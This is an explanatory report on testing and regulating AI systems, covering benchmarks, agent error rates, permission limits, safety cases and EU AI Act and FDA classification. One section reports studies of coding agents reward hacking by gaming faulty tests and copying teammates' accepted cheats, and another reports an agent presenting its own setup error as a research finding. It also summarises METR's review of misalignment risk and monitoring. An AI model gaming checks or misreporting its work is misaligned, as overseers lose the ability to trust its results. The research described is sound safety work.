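Some courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Such software is very hard to verify, even though it can be as narrow as a route planner. It might take a form with a few dozen answers and produce a score from 1 to 10, so its inputs and outputs are easy to describe.

The first difficulty is that if a score predicts behaviour over two years, evaluators have to wait two years to find out whether it was right. By then the police or the courts may have changed how they work. And when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a high score, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released.

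People also disagree about what counts as a correct prediction. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show who was arrested. Suppose that in each of two districts, 20% of the people released commit another crime within two years. Police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. A system that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate people from the first district as twice as risky on average, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

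Tests of this system could have all three properties that Wang and colleagues describe: a clear target, a defined set of inputs, and results that other teams could reproduce. But every team would repeat the same mistake, because they would all use arrests to measure crime. Collecting more data would not help unless it included crimes that the police had missed.

### A general-purpose model with a checker

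By contrast, a general-purpose model can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people can state a theorem and every step of its proof. A small, conventional program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. It accepts or rejects a proof by the same rules whether a professor or a chatbot wrote it.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes language models as tireless but fallible generators of candidates for such a checker. If a model produces a hundred wrong proofs and one right one, a working checker will accept only the right one. Most of the effort in formal proof used to go into writing out every detail, and models now do much of that work. Nobody has to verify the model itself, which may have far more parameters than any network in the verification competition.

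The checker cannot detect when a theorem differs from what its author meant. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list of names, along with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept the proof. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. A person still has to read the specification, although it is usually much shorter than the proof.

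A Lean check covers a single output, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in a region. Each new proof the model writes needs its own check, and a model with a perfect record in Lean may still give bad legal advice. How easily a system's work can be verified therefore depends more on the task and its checker than on how many other things the system can do. Breadth still matters in practice, because somebody has to build a checker for each kind of task, and people will ask a general-purpose model to do many things that have no checker.

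## What testing can and cannot show about a general agent

A test can show how often a general agent succeeded at particular tasks, with particular instructions and software. In use, people will give it other tasks, change its instructions and connect it to other software, so it may succeed much more or less often. But even if nobody can predict how well an agent will work, its operator can limit the damage by controlling what it can do.

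### When the task is open

A town council that wants an agent to deal with its email about parking permits might give it access to the inbox, the permit database and the payment system, and tell it to "handle parking enquiries".

That instruction does not specify a correct result. A resident who missed a deadline while in hospital might ask for a refund that the rules don't mention, and two experienced clerks might disagree about whether to pay it. Until someone decides, an evaluator cannot mark the agent's answer right or wrong.

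The range of inputs is also open-ended. A form has fixed fields, but an email can contain a blurred photograph of a gas bill, a complaint in Portuguese or a sentence that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from the council. Whereas a chess engine can only return a legal move, the agent can send messages, change records and move money, in any order.

The evaluators' findings also depend on the instructions, fine-tuning and software that the council chooses. If the council could connect or leave out each of ten programs, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of tools, even if the instructions stayed the same. The 3,000 tests without a failure that support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would cover only one of these sets.

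### Why benchmarks predict real work poorly

Developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare general-purpose models. The scores are a poor guide to real work, partly because prompts and fine-tuning affect them and partly because, according to Wang and colleagues, benchmark tasks often look nothing like the work people give to models.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" argues that testing a model by itself falls into the "framing trap" of ignoring the people and institutions around a system. A model might answer 95% of questions about parking rules correctly. Whether the other 5% do any harm depends on whether a clerk reads the answers before they go out and whether residents can appeal. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test it in every office that might use it.

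*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) looked for benchmarks that would help a government office choose an agent. The tasks had to be realistic, linked together as they are in a real process, and either drawn from the public sector or subject to the same legal and procedural demands. Each benchmark had to report cost and fairness as well as performance. The researchers used a language model to screen 1,304 papers, with experts validating the method, and found no benchmark that met all the criteria.

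The links between tasks matter because offices often go wrong before or after the main decision. Rystrøm and colleagues cite reviews of past failures, including the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims. The reviews found that officials had concentrated on the decision itself and neglected the steps around it. The criteria describe an ideal benchmark, and Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately did not consider whether anyone could build one. A council could still learn a lot from a less than ideal test, such as running an agent on last year's applications and comparing its decisions with the clerks'.

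Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

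In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye call this "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

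In November, Epoch reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two models at the top of its general index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

Another new benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it weak at software engineering. They left out government because they wanted to measure the fields where they expect the best models to matter most. A council couldn't use either set of results to decide which model to buy, because Epoch's results come from a handful of tasks at one research organisation and GDPx doesn't cover the council's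 kind of work.

### Small errors in long tasks

Most office jobs take many steps, and a single mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any failure ruins the job, an n-step job succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would then complete a 100-step job correctly about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
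|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small improvements in reliability at each step therefore make a large difference to long jobs. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on 100-step jobs from 37% to 90%. To finish 99% of such jobs, an agent would have to fail at no more than about one step in 10,000.

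Real errors are not independent, however, so the formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic when errors are concentrated in difficult jobs. Suppose half the jobs are easy, with a 99.9% success rate per step, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but the agent would finish 90% of the easy jobs and 15% of the hard ones, or about 53% overall instead of 37%.

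An early mistake can also lead to later ones. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Its later steps might have been flawless with sound data. Testing each step separately with correct data would have missed this kind of failure.

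An agent can often recover from a mistake if something catches it. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten failed steps and never rejects a good one, and the agent repeats each rejected step until it passes. If 1% of attempts fail, only about 0.1% of steps end in an undetected error, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time.

The agent could also repeat the whole job. With a 37% chance of success each time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. But this only helps if someone can tell which attempt was right. It also works badly when a model fails for the same reason every time, since a model that misreads a date on a scanned letter will probably misread it again. And some steps, such as sending an email or paying a refund, cannot be repeated safely.

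Agents already manage some long tasks well. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that requires a long series of decisions. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of attempts, while top human players win an estimated 85%. A player can make a poor move and still win, and many real jobs can also be done well without getting every step right.

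### Accuracy and consistency

A model's average accuracy does not show whether it gives the right answer every time. To distinguish occasional success from consistent success, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, but pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

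The first measure suits a mathematician who can run every attempted proof through a checker and keep the one that works, while the second suits a council that sends out whatever the agent writes without checking it.

A different model could average the same 90% by always succeeding at nine-tenths of tasks and always failing at the rest. Both measures would then be 90%. This model might be easier to use safely, since the operator could find the tasks it fails at and give them to a person.

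*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants in a group.

The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. When they needed to succeed only once in several attempts, they scored 100%. So they could usually do the task but sometimes failed anyway. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-case and consistent scores ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

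These figures overstate how often the models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the groups only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. They also tested single answers, not agents. An agent has more ways to fail, because its software can break or return something unexpected, but it may also be able to check its own work.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

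An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. "Reward hacking" means getting a good score without doing the task properly. The agents had to solve programming problems, some with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions were not to work around the test, and they could report it instead.

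One experiment gave 720 agents a problem to solve alone. Some saw only the problem, while others also saw a working cheat, presented as an anonymous piece of code, a teammate's accepted answer or an accepted answer with a higher score. Later experiments put agents in teams with a shared record that labelled each teammate's work as accepted or rejected.

*THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one team experiment, 94% of the agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only legitimate work. In a separate experiment, 34% of the agents cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat. It also reports that in networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after Vaid planted a cheat.

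The effect depends heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used a single model. Newsroom America reports that another, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Warnings from agents that followed the rules also limited the spread.

Test results also depend on the setting. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a codebase and ran the programming agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, which by the 3/n rule supports a copying rate below 1.5% for that code and task. It also never removed the cheat, so it left a known kind of fault in place. Mawer concludes that agents pick up cheating from the rules for accepting work rather than from the code they see.

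Both sets of results can be right, because seeing a cheat in old code is different from seeing a record that the grader has just accepted one. Tests of one agent therefore give the council weak evidence about five agents that share a work log. The council would have to test the five together, and retest them if it changed how they see each other's work.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

General agents are improving quickly, so test results can go out of date within months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes a task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. In February, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own tasks with AI, and it failed at all of them. By October, Epoch had partly automated simple chart-making, and had dropped a task of that kind from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually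 got it right on the first try.

Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models come close to human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick thinks their remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. If so, they will also be harder to test for. Anyone can see that a model has miscounted coffee mugs, but it takes an expert to notice that a well-written research plan will not answer its question.

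More capable agents may make fewer mistakes, but they could also do more harm if they pursued the wrong goal. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend, was low. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

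METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on unpublished examples, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

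An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound for the model that the evaluators tested. The argument gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the developer changes nothing else. Anthropic would then need better evidence that its models have the intended goals, or that its safeguards would work if the models did not have those goals.

### Limiting what an agent can do

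The council can limit how much the agent spends without understanding the model. It can set the payment system to accept at most 20 refunds a day from the agent's account, each of no more than £100. The agent can then pay out at most £2,000 a day, whatever the model produces. Ordinary software determines which actions are possible, as the legal-move generator does in a chess engine. Engineers can test the payment system much more thoroughly than they can test the model.

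The council could also let the agent read the permit database but not delete anything from it. A log of every action would help staff find and correct mistakes, though not prevent them, as long as someone reads the log and the agent cannot alter it.

For riskier actions, the council can require a person's approval. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on each of 500 requests a day needs almost three hours, and may start approving them without thinking. If 1% of the requests are harmful and the clerk catches 90% of those, about one still gets through every two days. It would make more sense to require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and to show the clerk what the agent will do as well as the agent's explanation.

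Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't ensure that it does its work well. The council's agent could stay within every limit and still refuse valid applications or send a resident's address to the wrong person. Tighter limits also make the agent less useful. Without permission to send email, for example, it cannot answer residents, and with enough restrictions it becomes a tool that drafts replies for a clerk.

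### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It lists the serious ways the system could cause harm and gives reasons to believe that each is impossible, unlikely or limited in its effects. Some of the claims for the parking agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When to review it |
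|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay out more than £2,000 a day | Tests of the payment system, and a check that the agent has no other access to money | New payment software or limits |
| The agent cannot open other departments' files | A review of its account, and tests by people who did not set it up | Any change to its access |
| Clerks catch most wrong refusals | A trial with known errors mixed into ordinary cases | More cases per clerk, or new staff |
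| Staff can stop the agent within five minutes | Drills, including at night | Changes to staffing or software |
| The model could not cause a particular serious harm even if it tried | Capability tests using the best available instructions and tools | Any new model, tools or fine-tuning |

The first two claims are the strongest, because they depend on conventional software and would hold even if the model behaved as badly as possible. The claim about clerks depends on people, so the council would have to measure how well they catch errors. If clerks caught all 60 errors in a trial, they could still be missing up to about 5% of errors in general. The trial would also have to include plausible-looking errors, since a clerk may catch every obvious mistake and miss most of the subtle ones.

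The last claim is the kind METR relied on. Evaluators can show that a model can do a task by getting it to do the task once. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because another prompt or better tools might have worked. A sound safety case would therefore allow a margin between the ability the model showed in testing and the ability it would need to cause the harm.

The claims also have to fit together without gaps. The limit on refunds protects the council's money only if the agent cannot ask another agent with a higher limit to pay on its behalf. Someone outside the team that built the system should look for such gaps, since the builders usually want it to be put into use.

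Even a convincing safety case would cover only this agent in this office. A hospital could use the same model to schedule appointments, where a limit on parking refunds would not protect a patient if the agent cancelled their urgent scan.

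## Sorting systems by intended use

Regulators have long sorted products by what they are for and what happens if they fail. A faulty lift can kill its passengers, so its manufacturer has to meet stricter rules than the maker of a desk lamp. Regulators can sort software the same way without knowing how it works or what else it can do. They would treat an agent that handles parking permits and one that schedules hospital scans as two products, even if both used the same model.

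The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, mostly classifies systems by their intended use, which it calls their "intended purpose". This is the use that the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act's strictest rules apply only to software that counts as an AI system and is high-risk because of its use or its role in a product.

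### What counts as an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The autonomy requirement excludes very little. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program has enough autonomy if a person types in the input and the program works out the result. Therefore, both tools and agents can be AI systems.

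The requirement to infer excludes more systems. The Commission counts two families of techniques as AI: machine learning, and programs that reason from knowledge people have written down, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Its examples of the second family include "search and optimisation methods". Yet its guidelines exclude a chess program that uses minimax search with a hand-written evaluation, because the program applies fixed rules and learns nothing from data. Minimax is a search method, so the two passages are hard to reconcile.

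The guidelines do not classify route planners or Stockfish, so what follows is an inference from their examples. A planner that runs Dijkstra's algorithm on fixed travel times is probably not an AI system. It follows a fixed procedure, and it is simpler than the excluded chess program because it doesn't have to estimate anything. A lawyer could still argue the opposite by pointing to the word "search" in the Commission's list.

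Google Maps is a harder case because it uses machine learning to predict travel times. The Commission excludes some learned models that only supply estimates to an established calculation or speed it up. One of its examples is a satellite network that predicts demand and then allocates bandwidth, much as a map service predicts traffic and then chooses roads. But the Commission says the satellite model performs about as well as established methods, whereas Google's model greatly reduced large errors in some cities. Google's model also resembles one of the Commission's examples of an AI system, a program that predicts energy use from smart meters, weather forecasts and consumers' habits. On balance, a modern map service is probably an AI system.

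Early versions of Stockfish closely matched the excluded chess program, but newer ones evaluate positions with a trained neural network. Its developers could argue that the network falls under another of the Commission's exclusions, for a "learned approximation" that speeds up a search. This argument is fairly weak, because that exclusion is meant for changes that improve computing performance, and the network also changes which moves the engine chooses. Stockfish therefore probably became an AI system in 2020, although it still only played chess and was no more dangerous than before.

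A similar problem affects credit scores, with more serious consequences. Many lenders use logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors such as income and missed payments and converts the total into a probability. The guidelines list logistic regression among the established methods that fall outside the definition, but it is unclear whether they exclude every use of it. If they do, a lender could avoid the Act by using logistic regression instead of a neural network, even if both led to the same refusals. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, would still apply.

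The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions. The answer matters little for most software. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because they will be neither high-risk nor covered by its other specific rules.

### The exemption for research

AlphaFold relies on deep learning, so it is clearly an AI system, but Article 2(6) of the Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption includes their output, and the wording does not limit it to universities. A drug company that used AlphaFold to choose which proteins to study could probably rely on the exemption.

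The word "solely" limits the exemption. If a company built a product on AlphaFold that showed doctors whether a mutation in the wolframin gene was likely to make a patient ill, it could not claim the exemption for that product, because the product would be for diagnosis. EU rules on diagnostic devices would probably apply, and the product could also be high-risk under the AI Act. AlphaFold's predictions might be the same in both cases, but the doctor would use them to make a decision about a patient.

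An exemption based on purpose also does not account for what else a system could do. A biological tool that could help someone design a toxin can qualify as easily as a harmless one, as long as its developer supplies it only for research.

### When failure makes a product dangerous

Software that passes the first gate can be high-risk because of its role in a product or because the Act lists its use. Neither set of high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these amendments came into force on 27 July 2026.

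The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how to apply the test. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding.

The Act sets two conditions for products. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. The safety law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second condition can apply even if the manufacturer can follow official standards instead of using an outside assessor.

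A system can be a safety component because its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. For example, a camera system might stop a factory robot when a person comes too close. The 2026 regulation added this explanation to the Act's definition. It also says systems that only assist users, improve efficiency or add convenience do not have a safety function.

A system with no safety function is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of two programs that save energy at home. One adjusts how a gas appliance burns its fuel, and it is a safety component because a fault could fill the house with carbon monoxide. The other learns when the residents want the heating on, and it is not a safety component because a fault would only leave them cold or with a higher bill. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in its July 2026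 summary that a provider can't avoid the rules by calling a system a "performance optimiser" if it could realistically fail in a dangerous way.

The draft likewise covers lane-keeping software, since it could steer a car into another vehicle. A self-driving taxi would meet this test even more clearly. However, the AI Act leaves most detailed requirements for cars to vehicle-safety law, and those for aircraft to aviation-safety law. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, so a factory robot will mainly have to meet the requirements of machinery law.

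A map app on a driver's phone probably falls outside these rules because it is not part of the car that the carmaker submits for safety approval, even though bad directions can kill, as they allegedly did in Hickory. Navigation built into a car is harder to classify. The Commission says the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and a carmaker could argue that drivers are supposed to watch the road whatever the screen shows.

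### One routing program, several classifications

Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only the specific uses under each heading count. The Commission can add to the list, but a regulator cannot treat another use as high-risk just because it seems dangerous.

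The list's critical infrastructure category includes safety components for managing road traffic. The European Commission interprets this as covering only systems for a road authority or traffic operator that an EU country has formally identified as critical. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, while software that analyses traffic flow without changing anything is not.

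The draft's high-risk examples include a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, because a bridge could collapse and kill a driver if the system missed one. A consumer map that still shows a collapsed bridge as passable could also lead to a driver's death, but it would probably not be high-risk, since the map company doesn't manage the road.

The draft's examples from other areas show how much the classification of a routing program could depend on its use.

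| Use | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting flights, hotels and itineraries to employees | No | Employees can choose something else within company rules |
| Telling couriers where demand will be high | No | Couriers can ignore the advice without any penalty |
| Giving each delivery to the nearest courier | Generally no | Location is a neutral requirement of the job |
| Giving fewer deliveries to couriers who often decline them | Yes | The system allocates work according to personal behaviour |
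| Deciding which ambulance to send to an emergency | Yes | The system dispatches emergency services |

A developer could use the same shortest-path code in all five systems, and a checker could confirm every route. The harm to couriers who get fewer deliveries comes from using past behaviour to assign work, which a test of the routing code would not cover.

Sorting by use also has a practical advantage. A company that schedules couriers can work out which row of the table describes its product before writing any code, without having to measure the product's intelligence or predict everything it might do.

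### What "narrow" means in the Act

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk category if it performs a "narrow procedural task", improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. The provider decides whether one of these grounds applies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for these systems, but the 2026 regulation kept a simplified version.

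"Narrow" here describes a system's part in a decision, not its range of abilities. In the Commission's examples from immigration offices, a system qualifies for the exception if it files visa documents under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", or if it finds exact duplicates. A system that also marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because an official may then pay less attention to some of the evidence.

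A large language model that a provider sets up only to file these documents could therefore qualify, even though the model can do many other tasks, while a small program that only ranks applicants could not. The Act also denies the exception to any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like their reliability, health or performance at work.

A small change in a system's role can change its classification. Suppose a recruiter lists the duties and qualifications for a job, and a program turns the list into an advertisement. The draft treats this as a narrow procedural task. If the program chooses the required qualifications itself, it becomes high-risk, because an unnecessary requirement could exclude suitable people before they apply.

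### Narrow systems that decide about people

Regulators don't treat narrow systems as harmless. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may take in CVs and return a list of five names. It has no access to email or money and cannot act on its ranking, but the Commission classifies it as high-risk because it can affect whether people find work.

Under the draft guidelines, a recruiter's freedom to overrule the ranking has no effect on whether the software falls under a listed use, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use it as a reason to avoid the others. The software can rank very low for autonomy and generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and still face some of the Act's strictest rules.

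The approach makes sense for a system that many people depend on. Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, and a suitable applicant applies for five jobs. If the five employers used different programs with this error rate and independent errors, the chance of five wrong rejections would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all used the same program with the same settings, the chance would be 20%, because the same CV would get the same result each time and a single fault could shut the applicant out of all five jobs.

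Because the use is clear, the provider also knows what to test. For example, it can check whether the program rejects suitable women more often than suitable men, or penalises employment gaps caused by illness. Such tests are imperfect, since past hiring decisions are a poor guide to who would have done the job well.

Software that estimates whether someone will repay a loan is also high-risk if it affects access to essential services. The draft includes in this category credit scores that an agency passes to others for decisions about mortgages, housing or phone contracts. The tenant-screening system in Wang and colleagues' example could therefore be high-risk in the EU if it produced a credit score.

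The boundaries are sometimes awkward. A system that decides whether someone is creditworthy is high-risk, but one that only uses an existing score to set the interest rate is not, even though a rate of 30% could prevent someone from borrowing as effectively as a refusal. The draft excludes scores for premium credit cards and holiday loans. It also excludes fraud detection, although a false accusation of fraud could also lead to a refusal.

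Regulators have to draw a line somewhere, and a list of uses lets a borrower or a court see where it is and argue about whether it is in the right place. The list can go out of date, so the Act requires the Commission to review it every year.

### Medical devices in the United States

American law has long sorted medical products in a similar way. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. To determine intent, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at the label, advertisements and the maker's other statements. It can also consider the product's design and how the maker sells it, so a disclaimer doesn't necessarily keep a product from being classified as a device.

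A program such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, would not normally count as a medical device when used for laboratory research. If a company sold the same program to tell patients whether they had a genetic disease, it probably would. The FDA would then want evidence of how well it diagnoses the disease, which AlphaFold's results on structure prediction don't provide.

In 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals from medical device requirements. Exempt software may recommend a treatment, for instance, if the doctor can independently review the reasons and doesn't have to rely mainly on the recommendation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to say that it would not enforce device requirements for some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate.

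This exemption depends on a professional who can judge the advice, so it does not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly. The developer of a general chatbot usually argues more simply that it offers the chatbot for general information, not for diagnosis or treatment. A user can still send the chatbot a photograph of a mole and ask whether it looks like cancer, but a company that sold an app specifically to answer that question would generally need the FDA's permission first.

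In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks developers of AI-enabled devices to explain who will use the device and how it fits into medical care, and to submit evidence of how well it works. These questions are useful for the mole app but don't help much with a general chatbot whose developer has never presented it as a device.

The difference is partly reasonable. The FDA does not approve medical encyclopedias, which can also help readers guess what is wrong with them. But a chatbot can ask about a patient's symptoms, look at the photograph and give a personal answer, which is much closer to what a doctor does. If many people use it that way, the developer's description no longer accurately reflects how it is used. The FDA could treat the chatbot as a device if the developer promoted it for diagnosis, but widespread use by patients is weaker evidence of what the developer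 intends.

### When a system has no single use

A general-purpose agent is hard to sort by intended use because people can use it in many fields. A small shop owner might ask an agent which of 60 job applicants to interview, then ask it to order printer paper. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the agent's developer may never learn that the owner used it this way.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The provider has to describe the limits clearly in all its materials. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements or examples encourage them.

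This rule prevents a company from advertising an agent as a complete office assistant while banning recruitment in small print. It works less well for an honest developer. A developer that accepts high-risk status has to show that the agent is accurate and safe enough for its intended use, which could include hiring, exam marking and emergency dispatch. Each use needs different data and a different standard of success. No developer could test an agent properly for all of them, and most customers might only want it to write emails.

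If the developer of a general-purpose agent excludes high-risk uses, the agent can usually still perform them. The developer could train it to refuse such requests, but it would have to recognise them. "Summarise these CVs and put the strongest first" is much the same request as "Rank these candidates", but harder to recognise. Even "summarise these CVs" might lead to a biased choice.

The Act can also shift responsibility to whoever changes a system's purpose. If a recruitment agency configures a general-purpose agent to shortlist candidates, the agency can take on the provider's duties. This is sensible, because the agency knows what it wants the agent to do and can test it on real vacancies. It is less clear whether the shop owner has changed the agent's purpose by typing one request, and few shop owners could carry out a provider's duties anyway.

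Dividing an agent into parts does not exempt it from the rules. One component might extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third draft the invitations to interview. On its own, the first could look like a narrow procedural task. The European Commission says regulators should judge the whole system if its parts together influence the decision, and it specifically applies this to agents.

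Some serious failures have no connection with a listed use. A shopping agent could spend a customer's rent money on the wrong flights, but personal shopping is not in Annex III. The rules for products would not cover this mistake either, because the European Commission does not count a purely financial loss as a danger to health, safety or property. The agent can make the mistake because it has access to the bank account, and such access is not part of the Act's high-risk test.

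The 2026 regulation bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Paul, Weiss, the ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems whose providers intend them to make such images, but it also extends to general image generators if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

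Providers of general image generators cannot use their stated purpose as a defence. They have to consider whether people can make the system produce forbidden results and take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is practical because lawmakers can describe those results and testers can try to produce them. Unfair hiring is harder to regulate this way because a shortlist of five names looks much the same whether or not the agent chose them fairly.

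Legislators cannot write a separate ban for every harm that a general-purpose system might cause. The Act therefore also places some duties on the developers of general-purpose models, however customers intend to use those models.

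## Sorting models by generality and training compute

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A recruitment agency that built a shortlisting program on another company's model would have had to show that the program was accurate, but the other company would not have had to explain how it had trained or tested the model. EU governments and the European Parliament added rules for these models during the negotiations, which became more urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

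Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. They must also keep technical documents for regulators, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models can skip most of the paperwork but still need the copyright policy and the summary. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

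### How the EU identifies a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other systems. A developer can't easily tell from this whether a particular model qualifies, because the definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well the model must do them.

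The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give a simpler test. A model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Language can be written or spoken, and computer code counts as text.

Training compute is useful here because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. For a typical language model, it is roughly

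6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters would therefore reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose that level because it is typical for models of this size trained on large amounts of data, and the Act's introduction says that such models should count as general.

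The Commission had suggested a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP when it consulted the public. It raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

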